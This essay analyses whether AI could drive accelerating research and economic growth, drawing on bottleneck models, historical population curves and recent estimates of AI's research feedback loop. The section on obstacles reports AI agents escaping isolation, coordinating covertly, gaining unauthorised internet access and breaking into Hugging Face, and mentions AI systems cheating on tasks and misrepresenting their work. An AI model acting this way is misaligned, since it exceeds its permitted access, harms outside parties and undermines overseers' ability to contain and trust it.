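A bottleneck stops growth only if the scarce input stays fixed. If experiments double every year, output will eventually double every year too, but no faster, whatever happens to thinking. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) applies this idea to the whole economy and suggests that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". It builds on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy while slower sectors grow. As a more recent example, Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100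 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. He expects such "weak links" to slow any acceleration that AI brings.

### Scarce inputs in AI research

AI workers can supply thinking, but AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 per cent into final training runs. AI workers also run on chips, so a laboratory with a fixed supply has to divide it between running AI workers and running experiments.

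Data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can partly replace internet data by generating their own attempts and learning from automatic checks. In AI research, an AI agent can similarly change a training program and measure whether the new version learns faster. In biology, feedback may have to come from slower, more expensive tests on real cells or patients.

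Human judgement is the hardest of these inputs to measure. Chan and his coauthors report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. People may also remain better at deciding which problems are worth working on. If a person has to make that decision for every project, a laboratory with a million AI workers could still run short of people to direct them.

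### Can thinking replace computing power?

Computing power is the only input on this list for which economists have tried to estimate, from company records, how easily other inputs can replace it. A good researcher can save compute by designing a better experiment or ruling out a bad idea in advance. But some ideas may work in a small model and fail in a large one, and only a large-scale test will reveal the problem.

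In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If compute can easily substitute for researchers, the companies should have greatly increased their compute per employee. They tested this with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and allowed for permanent differences between the companies.

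In their first model, they count raw compute and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so thinking could readily replace compute. In their second, they count experiments close to the size of the leading models and estimate an elasticity of −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

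The results differ because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves but a leading model needs ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. The same company records can therefore be interpreted as a shift towards compute as it became cheaper, or as continued spending on full-size experiments as they became more expensive.

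The software loop depends heavily on which model is right. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates when the return ratio exceeds 1, as usual. If it is below 1 and compute is fixed, software progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as technology advances. But if ideas did become easier to find, a fixed human staff could already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1, acceleration is still possible but requires a higher return ratio. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 give a return ratio of 1.2. If thinking and compute contribute equally to research, extra thinking has only half its usual effect on progress, and the growth exponent falls from 1.1 to 0.8.

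Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, although the second model is supposed to measure how companies adjusted it. The ratio is also very different from the nine to one implied by the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year, perhaps because the two sources define research compute differently. It would not matter if the ratio were wrong by a constant factor, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be distorted.

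The first model has somewhat better data but fails a simple check. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. Cunningham and his coauthors, who include Whitfill and Wu, still called the findings inconclusive in September 2026.

How much computing power limits AI research depends heavily on how well small experiments predict what will happen in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A one-time gain of this kind would raise the limit without removing it. But if each generation of AI finds ways to learn more from small experiments, the number of useful experiments will grow with capability, and the feedback loop will ease its own bottleneck.

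### Growth spurts

A bottleneck can also follow a period of acceleration. Suppose 90 per cent of the compute for training a model goes to a process that AI can make more efficient, and 10 per cent to a process that it can't. Total compute is the sum of the two, so overall efficiency is 1/(0.1 + 0.9/a), where a is the efficiency of the first process. In the table, a takes a year to double the first time, and each later doubling takes a third less time than the one before.

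| Doublings of a | Time for this doubling | Overall efficiency afterwards | Growth in overall efficiency, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1.8 | 82% |
| 2 | 8 months | 3.1 | 120% |
| 3 | 5.3 months | 4.7 | 160% |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 6.4 | 182% |
| 5 | 2.4 months | 7.8 | 173% |
| 6 | 1.6 months | 8.8 | 142% |
| 7 | 1.1 months | 9.3 | 106% |

The growth rate rises for almost two and a half years, and anyone fitting the growth equation to data from this period would find an exponent above 1. Then growth slows, and overall efficiency never exceeds 10. A real spurt would probably end sooner, because the first process accelerates through better AI, which depends on overall efficiency. In the table, the first process keeps accelerating even after overall growth slows.

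Cunningham and his coauthors call this a growth spurt and consider it likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of model development more than others. They expect the largest gains where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network. A spurt stalls unless AI also speeds up work on the other process. The overall growth rate looks the same at first in a spurt and in the start of a longer acceleration, so to distinguish them we would need to know which parts of the training process are improving.

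The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar argument from his own experience in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. AI agents can already lower a model's error on a chosen test by repeatedly adjusting the training program, but he thinks the best researchers do the harder work of making many ideas function together in one large system. In post-training, he says, over 90 per cent of the challenge is gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that AutoML promised to automate the search for better models while he was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job. AutoML could do far less than today's agents, so its failure is weak evidence about them. His point about combining ideas is stronger, since an agent's success on a single test shows little about whether it can do that.

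### Coordinating a very large workforce

Even an AI workforce that could do every research task might be too large to use well. In Jones's equation, enough extra researchers can make progress as fast as we like, although each one adds less than the last. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there must be a limit to how fast progress can go, however many researchers are added. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds, each depending on the results of the last.

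Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing work among researchers and combining their results. Effective research effort is then limited by the workforce or by this technology, whichever is scarcer. If parallelization technology improves as fast as the workforce grows, the usual models still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves at most fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

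AI workers may be easier to coordinate than people, but similar copies also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Lambert says a researcher gains a lot from managing three or four AI agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and he doubts that many could think of 300 or 400 tasks for them every day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem.

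Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He says hardly anyone has studied how quickly coordination can improve. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how large a group can get before extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how far that limit can move, which matters more for the feedback loop.

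### How bottlenecks loosen

The opening example keeps b at 1, but people can move to the work that AI can't do. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them. If everyone who used to do those tasks moves to the other half, b doubles and the limit on output rises from 2 to 4. If only 10 per cent of tasks still need people, each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers and the limit is 100, and if only 1 per cent do, the limit is 10,000.

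This is why Tadepalli can find a lasting acceleration in a model where AI never automates every task. He uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, which puts the limit at about 370 if people still do the last 10 per cent of tasks. These high limits assume that anyone can do any of the remaining work. If the last tasks need a rare kind of judgement, a laboratory can't give them to programmers whose old work AI now does.

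Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks across the whole economy don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In their economic loop, part of the extra output from AI workers pays for more research and for chips to run more AI workers. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues get their most striking results, however, from versions of the model without bottlenecks. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their column about the paper, reports that explosive growth needs AI to do only 13 per cent of tasks, if automation is equal in every sector. Automating 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research would do about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production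 of final goods, because returns to hardware research have historically diminished much less steeply than returns in other sectors.

The 13 per cent threshold assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so plenty of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. If AI automated 13 per cent of tasks and supplied each with a million times as much labour as before, output would rise nearly sevenfold under this assumption, and more AI labour would raise it further. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI labour would raise output by only 32 per cent. Davidson and his coauthors acknowledge that assuming an elasticity of 1 rules out bottlenecks, which they believe are important.

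The simulation that reaches a singularity within six years also leaves out bottlenecks. Davidson and his coauthors call it an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach infinity. The six-year figure is an estimate of how fast the loops could run without bottlenecks, so it can't be evidence that there will be none. Their argument that fast automation can overcome bottlenecks is more useful, but as Chan and colleagues note, we lack data on which tasks will be hard to automate and how much they will constrain progress.

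The economic loop could ease the compute bottleneck in particular. Davidson and his coauthors report that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. If compute for experiments grew at that pace, a laboratory limited by compute could still more than triple its research effort every year. Cunningham and his coauthors note that this loop already operates inside companies, where better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips.

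Loops that are too weak on their own can together accelerate progress, as with software and chip design. In the model of Cunningham and his coauthors, where compute and data accumulate in proportion to output, a software loop of strength 0.6 passes the threshold if the economic loops add more than 0.4. But the economic loops are slower, and shortages of power or capital may slow the growth of compute.

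### Obstacles that grow with capability

Complexity, checking and regulation can also slow the loop, and their effect depends on whether they grow with capability. In the growth equation A' = kA^m, an obstacle that always takes the same share of progress lowers only k, so it can delay acceleration but not prevent it. An obstacle that is negligible today but halves the pace each time capability rises 32-fold lowers m by 0.2, for example from 1.1 to 0.9, so percentage growth slows indefinitely instead of accelerating. Only the second obstacle is negative feedback, and it matters more in the long run.

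Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, called one such obstacle the complexity brake. He argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. In support, Lambert quotes a claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since. This is weak evidence, because some patents are worth thousands of others. The brake is plausible, but β in Jones's equation already measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Subtracting something for the brake from an estimate of the return ratio may therefore count the same difficulty twice.

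Lambert applies the idea to AI companies and predicts "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to its own development but friction uses up much of the gain. He attributes the friction to narrow optimisation, crowded workforces and, to a minor degree, internal politics over who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. This claim is much stronger than he needs to rule out a runaway, because any m below 1 would prevent one, while linear growth requires m to fall to 0. He gives good reasons to expect friction but doesn't estimate its size.

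Checking for errors could become negative feedback even as AI grows more reliable. A laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments and gets 1 per cent wrong has ten mistakes to find. If AI lets it run 100,000 with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it has a hundred. The mistakes may also be harder to spot. Chan and his coauthors report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. The extra checking hardly matters where a program can do it, as when measuring the speed of a new algorithm. But if people have to judge whether a new model is safe to trust with the next stage of research, their time becomes a bottleneck.

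Regulation can be either kind of obstacle. A requirement to file the same report for every new model adds a fixed amount of work, while a rule that demands stronger safeguards as models become more capable acts as opposing feedback. Chan and his coauthors want governments to consider requiring companies to report the share of research done by AI and the pace of efficiency gains. They also want policymakers to prepare their responses in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal lawmaking. Such a system could provide some opposing feedback if governments acted on the reports.

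In 2026, developers also paused some of their own work. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Chan and his coauthors describe how the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, another agent got past internet restrictions during a training run. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that OpenAI then announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models.

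These pauses fit Maruyama's definition of a loop that counteracts change. Greater capability made the break-in possible, and the break-in led the company to stop some of the work that increases capability. The first pause was weak feedback because it lasted only two weeks, less than 4 per cent of a year. Similar pauses would lower the growth exponent only if they became longer or more frequent as capability rose. The second pause was broader than the first, but two pauses are too few to establish a trend.

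The length of such a pause depends on how quickly the company can develop better safeguards. If AI speeds up that work as much as the rest of AI research, pauses may stay short. Otherwise, safeguards become the bottleneck, at least for companies willing to wait for them. A company that pauses alone slows its own feedback loop but not its competitors'.

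## What the historical record shows

World population is the longest record of feedback between intelligence and technology. For most of history, better tools mainly led to more food, which supported more people, who could invent more tools. If this feedback was strong enough, population should have grown faster than exponentially.

### The doomsday formula

In 1960 the physicist and cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot argued in *Science* that it had. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so they multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the three researchers used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. Their best fit was

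N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t the calendar year. This is the growth equation with m very close to 2. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains, and the population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

The table compares the formula with estimates from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and, for 2025, with a United Nations figure from StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026).

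| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 833 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.63 billion |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 1980 | 3.97 billion | 4.45 billion |
| Mid-2025 | 131 billion | 8.23 billion |

Von Foerster and his colleagues reported a typical error of 7 per cent on their own data. Their formula fits Kremer's figures much worse for the early centuries, though the general shape is right. It did surprisingly well after 1960. In the 1970s and 1980s it was closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections, and the population didn't fall below its prediction until about 1993.

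On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people. If the population had kept growing at its 1960s rate of 2 per cent a year, there would have been more than 11 billion. So growth since 1960 has been slower than exponential, let alone hyperbolic.

### Kremer's model

Von Foerster's explanation of the pattern was loose. The economist Michael Kremer derived it from two assumptions, one for each link of the loop.

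The first comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is limited, so each extra person lowers output per head. If land accounts for a third of output, output per head is A/N^(1/3), where A is the level of technology and N is the population. Whenever people have more than they need to subsist, the population grows until the surplus is gone. Output per head therefore stays constant, so N rises in proportion to A³. A 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually raises the population by about 3 per cent.

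The second assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. A plough costs no more to invent if a million farmers copy it than if ten do, so twice as many people improve everyone's technology twice as fast:

A'/A = gN

where g is the research productivity of one person. Since population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms, N'/N = 3gN, and multiplying by N gives

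N' = 3gN²

Population grows with its own square, as in von Foerster's formula.

Population growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. Under Jones's equation for research, the growth rate of population is proportional to N^(λ − β/3). With λ = 1 and β = 1, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, but the growth rate still rises with the two-thirds power of population. Harder ideas have such a small effect because each 1% gain in technology brings about a 3% gain in population.

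Kremer tested the prediction that the population growth rate is proportional to population, using 37 periods starting a million years ago. Each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the prediction requires. Average growth over very long periods also rose, from below 0.00073 per cent a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC to 0.037 per cent from then to the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from then to 1600.

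Over shorter periods the pattern is much less regular. World population rose from 50 million in 1000 BC to 190 million in AD 200, yet its growth rate fell from 0.14 per cent a year to zero. Kremer regards such interruptions, along with the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, as shocks that average out in the long run. This is reasonable, but it means treating more than a thousand years of falling growth rates as only weak evidence against the theory.

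Kremer's other test avoids this problem by comparing places instead of periods. At the end of the ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and almost ended contact between them until about 1500. If all the regions began with similar technology and equally dense populations, the largest had the most inventors and should have pulled ahead. Kremer set the model's research productivity to match the Old World and calculated what the model implied for the other regions.

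| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | Set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions' technology followed the same order as their size. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmania had neither of these tools, and its people lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of nearby Flinders Island, which is tiny, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that remained inhabited, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

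This ranking is better evidence of a causal link than the world totals, because two quantities that merely rise together over time could not produce it. But a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors hardly mattered. The model also predicts only about a sixth of the population density the Americas reached. Kremer suggests this may be partly because he treated sub-Saharan Africa as fully connected to the rest of the Old World.

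### Where the loop broke

Kremer's fitted line implies that a world of 8.3 billion people should be growing by more than 4 per cent a year. StatisticsTimes puts the actual rate for 2026 at 0.83 per cent, about the same as in 1900, when the population was a fifth as large. Growth peaked at 2.28 per cent in 1963, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2025), only three years after von Foerster's article. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A quarter of people already live in countries whose population has peaked.

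Population growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer, not because of famine. INED's *All countries* gives the current world average as 2.2 children per woman. Kremer lists several reasons economists have offered for the decline. For example, higher wages increase the income parents give up when they spend time raising children, and parents with more education tend to have smaller families.

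A fuller version of Kremer's model accounts for the slowdown in population growth. Technology improves faster as the population grows, but people can only reproduce so quickly. Eventually the population can't keep up with technology, so income per head rises. Once income is high enough, further increases lower the birth rate, and population growth slows. This explains why the same process could speed up growth for thousands of years and then stop doing so. Kremer published the model in 1993, when growth had already been slowing for two decades, so the slowdown was not a bold prediction.

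The feedback loop broke at the link from technology back to intelligence. While people lived near subsistence, N rose with A³, so the elasticity of the potential research workforce with respect to technology (θ) was about 3. Once people began having fewer children as they grew richer, better technology no longer added researchers through population growth, and θ fell to zero or below. Countries could still move a larger share of their people into research, but that share can't rise forever.

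### Was the model wrong, or did it lose a link?

We can read the break as a refutation. Von Foerster's formula fitted the past and kept working for three decades after publication, but then it went completely wrong. On this reading, a good fit alone is little reason to trust a similar curve for AI.

Another possibility is that the model was right about the feedback loop, but the loop broke when higher output stopped leading to faster population growth. AI might restore it by adding researchers without a larger population. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes how this could work across the economy. If machines can do what workers do, more output pays for more machines, which produce more output. Standard growth models then typically predict explosive growth.

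The link from people to technology has also been weaker than Kremer's simple version requires, which complicates this second reading. The population has grown fivefold since 1900, so by the equation A'/A = gN, technology should now be improving five times as fast. But US income per head has grown at a steady average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). Cutting the link from technology to population would stop the number of inventors from accelerating, but it wouldn't cancel the effect of the billions already born.

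Kremer argues that ideas have become harder to find. He shows that λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6 would explain both the long acceleration of population and a modern economy in which technology improves by 2 per cent a year while the population grows by 1 per cent. These values give a return ratio (λ/β) of 2, high enough for AI researchers to cause acceleration. But the calculation uses population growth as the growth rate of research effort. In rich countries, research effort has grown much faster than population, so the true return is probably much lower.

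The old loop also had a much lower threshold. With θ = 3, growth accelerates if the return ratio is above a third. With AI workers on a fixed supply of chips, θ is 1, so the ratio has to be above 1. At a ratio of 0.6, for example, population growth would have accelerated for thousands of years, but AI software research would gradually slow down. Past acceleration therefore shows that this kind of feedback is possible, but not that AI would restore it at the strength needed. The new link could be stronger if the supply of chips grew, or if AI workers became better as well as more numerous.

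The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that forecasts of this kind depend on "knife edge conditions", in which a small change in the returns to accumulated machines determines whether growth settles down or accelerates toward infinity. The forecast is only as reliable as the returns it assumes, but steady exponential growth is the real knife-edge case, because it requires an exponent of exactly 1.

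### Rival curves for the same history

Other researchers have fitted different models to the long record, and they disagree about what it implies for the future.

Andrey Korotayev's model, which Sandberg summarizes, is close to Kremer's but does not assume that the population adjusts instantly:

N' = a(bT − N)N
T' = cNT

Here T is technology, bT is the number of people it can support, and a, b and c are constants. The first equation describes logistic population growth towards the ceiling bT, and the second describes how that ceiling rises. On the model's hyperbolic path, the population stays at a fixed fraction of the ceiling, a/(a + c), and each grows at a rate proportional to its own square. Francis Heylighen has suggested that the slowdown in population growth since the 1970s is compatible with this model, because parents now have fewer children but invest more in each, so skills and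 technology matter more than numbers. He may be right, but if the model fits both faster and slower population growth, testing it requires a separate measure of skills.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) preferred a model with three periods of exponential growth and rejected continuous acceleration. He used estimates of total world output, which he thought measured human abilities better than population did now that wealth grows faster than population. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and the industrial mode has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. Each new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and eventually dominates it.

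If Hanson is right, feedback usually keeps growth steady, and the growth rate jumps only when people find a new way of doing things, such as farming. Such a change may not be able to begin until the economy reaches a certain size. Hanson thought another jump was possible within the next century. If it were as large as the earlier ones, output would double every one to three weeks.

Hanson's curves fit better than a hyperbola. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. However, each of his curves has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three, so some of the improvement was inevitable. His forecast has less support than the fit, because it relies on only two or three earlier jumps. In his preferred model, the industrial mode also becomes dominant around 2020, with growth rising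 towards 11 per cent a year. But world output roughly doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by less than 4 per cent a year.

In 2020, David Roodman returned to a model of continuous acceleration but added random shocks, so that an epidemic, for example, might delay an invention by centuries and affect everything that followed. He fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BC and found that the growth rate rises with the 0.55 power of output (standard error 0.05). This corresponds to m = 1.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

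That tiny probability comes from the equation. Roodman says the projection conflicts with the laws of physics, and he takes it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. The economy might grow enormously, perhaps because of AI, or collapse if it destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources.

Recent growth has been slower than the projection implies. Leaving out the shocks, a curve with this exponent that became infinite in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Actual growth was little more than half of that. The economy may have fallen behind the curve temporarily, as it did after the Black Death, or left it permanently. Roodman doesn't think we can rule out a temporary lag, because economists have no simple theory of why growth in the leading countries has been so steady. Jones attributes steady growth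 to a steadily growing population, but US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s without a matching fall in income growth.

Roodman also reports that most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions. If the model had the right amount of randomness, only a fifth of them should fall in that range, so the record is smoother than the model predicts. Real history may have been smoother, or the people who estimated the early figures may have smoothed them.

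### What the early figures can support

For most of history, nobody counted populations, so Kremer's figures before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology. Hanson's early output figures do not independently confirm the population curve, because the economist Brad De Long calculated them mostly from population figures, assuming a simple relation between population growth and income per head.

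Kremer's appendix shows how far the estimates differ. For the year 1, the ecologist Edward Deevey gives 133 million people, McEvedy and Jones give 170 million, and the middle of the demographer John Durand's range is 300 million. The disagreement about early farming is much larger:

| | Deevey | McEvedy and Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Population in 4000 BC | 86.5 million | 7 million |
| Population in the year 1 | 133 million | 170 million |
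| Average growth between those dates | 0.011% a year | 0.080% a year |

In Deevey's figures, the population multiplied sixteenfold between 8000 and 4000 BC and then almost stopped growing, which looks like a sudden jump that reached a limit. In McEvedy and Jones's figures, the population grew very little before 4000 BC and much faster afterward, which looks more like gradual acceleration. Hanson and proponents of the hyperbolic models disagree mainly about whether growth came in sudden jumps or accelerated gradually.

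Kremer found that both sets of figures give almost the same relationship between population and growth, with slopes of 0.522 and 0.524. He presents this as evidence that his result is robust, which it is, but only because the last few centuries largely determine the slope. Earlier growth rates were so close to zero that even large errors in them barely change it. The data are good enough to show that growth is far faster now than in the Stone Age, which all of these models accept, but not to show how it accelerated.

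### Lists of milestones

Some writers count important events instead of measuring population or output. The physicist Theodore Modis combined more than a dozen lists of milestones, such as the origin of life, the use of fire and the invention of writing. He assumed that all milestones were equally important and that a milestone's importance was the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, the sooner the next milestone follows, the more complexity a milestone added. Modis concluded that complexity follows a logistic curve and that we are near its midpoint, so milestones will soon start to come further apart.

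Ray Kurzweil used the same collection of lists to argue the opposite. He plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone occurred, on logarithmic scales, and got a nearly straight line that fell towards the present. He took this as evidence that progress would keep accelerating. Since a logistic curve is almost exponential until it approaches its midpoint, the milestones so far cannot show whether progress will keep accelerating or level off.

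A more basic problem is that people choose the milestones in hindsight and remember recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian lists ten events from 10,000 to 1,000 years ago, ten from 1,000 to 100 years ago, and ten from 100 to 10 years ago. The average gap falls from about 900 years to 90 and then to 9. On Kurzweil's scales this gives a straight line, even if important events happened at a constant rate. The gaps also shrink towards zero at whatever date the historian is writing, so a list made the same way in 1500 would have pointed to a singularity in 1500.

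Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked convenient events by showing that many lists from different authors showed the same pattern. This makes it less likely that one person's taste produced the pattern. But all the authors were modern and knew far more about the last century than about the Stone Age, so combining their lists would not remove the bias they share. Useful lists would need a rule for choosing events that treats every period equally, and the surviving evidence from early periods is probably too thin for that.

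### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for acceleration in modern economic statistics, which people don't select in hindsight. In a paper that first appeared in 2015, he asked what we should see if rapid progress in computing were about to cause an economic singularity. His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between information technology and other inputs.

The share of income that goes to information technology suggests how large the elasticity is. Suppose computers earn 5 per cent of all income and their price then halves ten times. If the elasticity is 2, people buy so many more computers that the share rises to about 98 per cent, and the economy grows at nearly the pace of computing. If it is 0.5, spending on computers falls and their share drops below 0.2 per cent, so faster progress in computing matters less and less to the economy.

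Nordhaus tested for several signs of an approaching singularity, including faster productivity growth and a faster rise in the amount of capital per unit of output. Most of the signs were absent. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had moved in the expected direction, but slowly, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

His tests are the most useful in this literature because he specified in advance what acceleration should look like, and anyone can repeat them as new data arrive. His data, however, predate the surge of AI investment in the 2020s. The tests would also be slow to detect feedback inside AI laboratories. These employ a tiny share of the workforce, so their research could speed up for some time before national productivity figures changed.

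## How strong the loop is in AI research now

Researchers have recently started to measure the feedback inside AI companies directly. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated from published data that the loop was too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself. Seven weeks later, METR estimated from internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two estimates are compatible because a loop well below the threshold for sustained acceleration can still double the pace of progress.

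### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and his coauthors base their estimate on their graph of AI research. In this graph, a total elasticity above 1 means that acceleration is self-sustaining, so progress keeps speeding up even if the numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed.

Two paths contribute to the total. The direct effect of existing algorithms contributes 1 − β, as in Jones's equation, and the other path runs through AI. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises AI capability by c per cent, 1 per cent more capability raises research effort by e per cent, and 1 per cent more effort raises the yearly gain by λ per cent. The total is 1 − β + λec, which exceeds 1 when

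r × e × c > 1

where r is the return ratio, λ/β.

Cunningham and his coauthors put r at about 1 and c at about 6.5, so e has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Because they define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

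To estimate the figure, Cunningham and his coauthors start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a more recent survey Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, which is below the threshold of 1.

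The growth exponent m differs from this strength because it also includes the direct path. For example, m is 0.78 when r = 1 and β = 0.5. Progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips, but less quickly than it would without AI's help.

### How far the estimate could move

The table shows how strong the loop is for different values of r and different productivity gains over those 16 points. Technical workers in a May 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. The return ratios of 0.8 and 2.1 follow from the slower and faster estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier.

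| Productivity gain | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.45 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the largest gain combined with the highest return ratio passes the threshold, and Cunningham and his coauthors think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but the programmers were wrong even about whether AI had helped. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its sample size, its question wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated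 answers.

Even an accurate figure for engineers' productivity would overstate the gain in research, because research also needs computing power. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour is also a third, making people four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, and the strength of the loop falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

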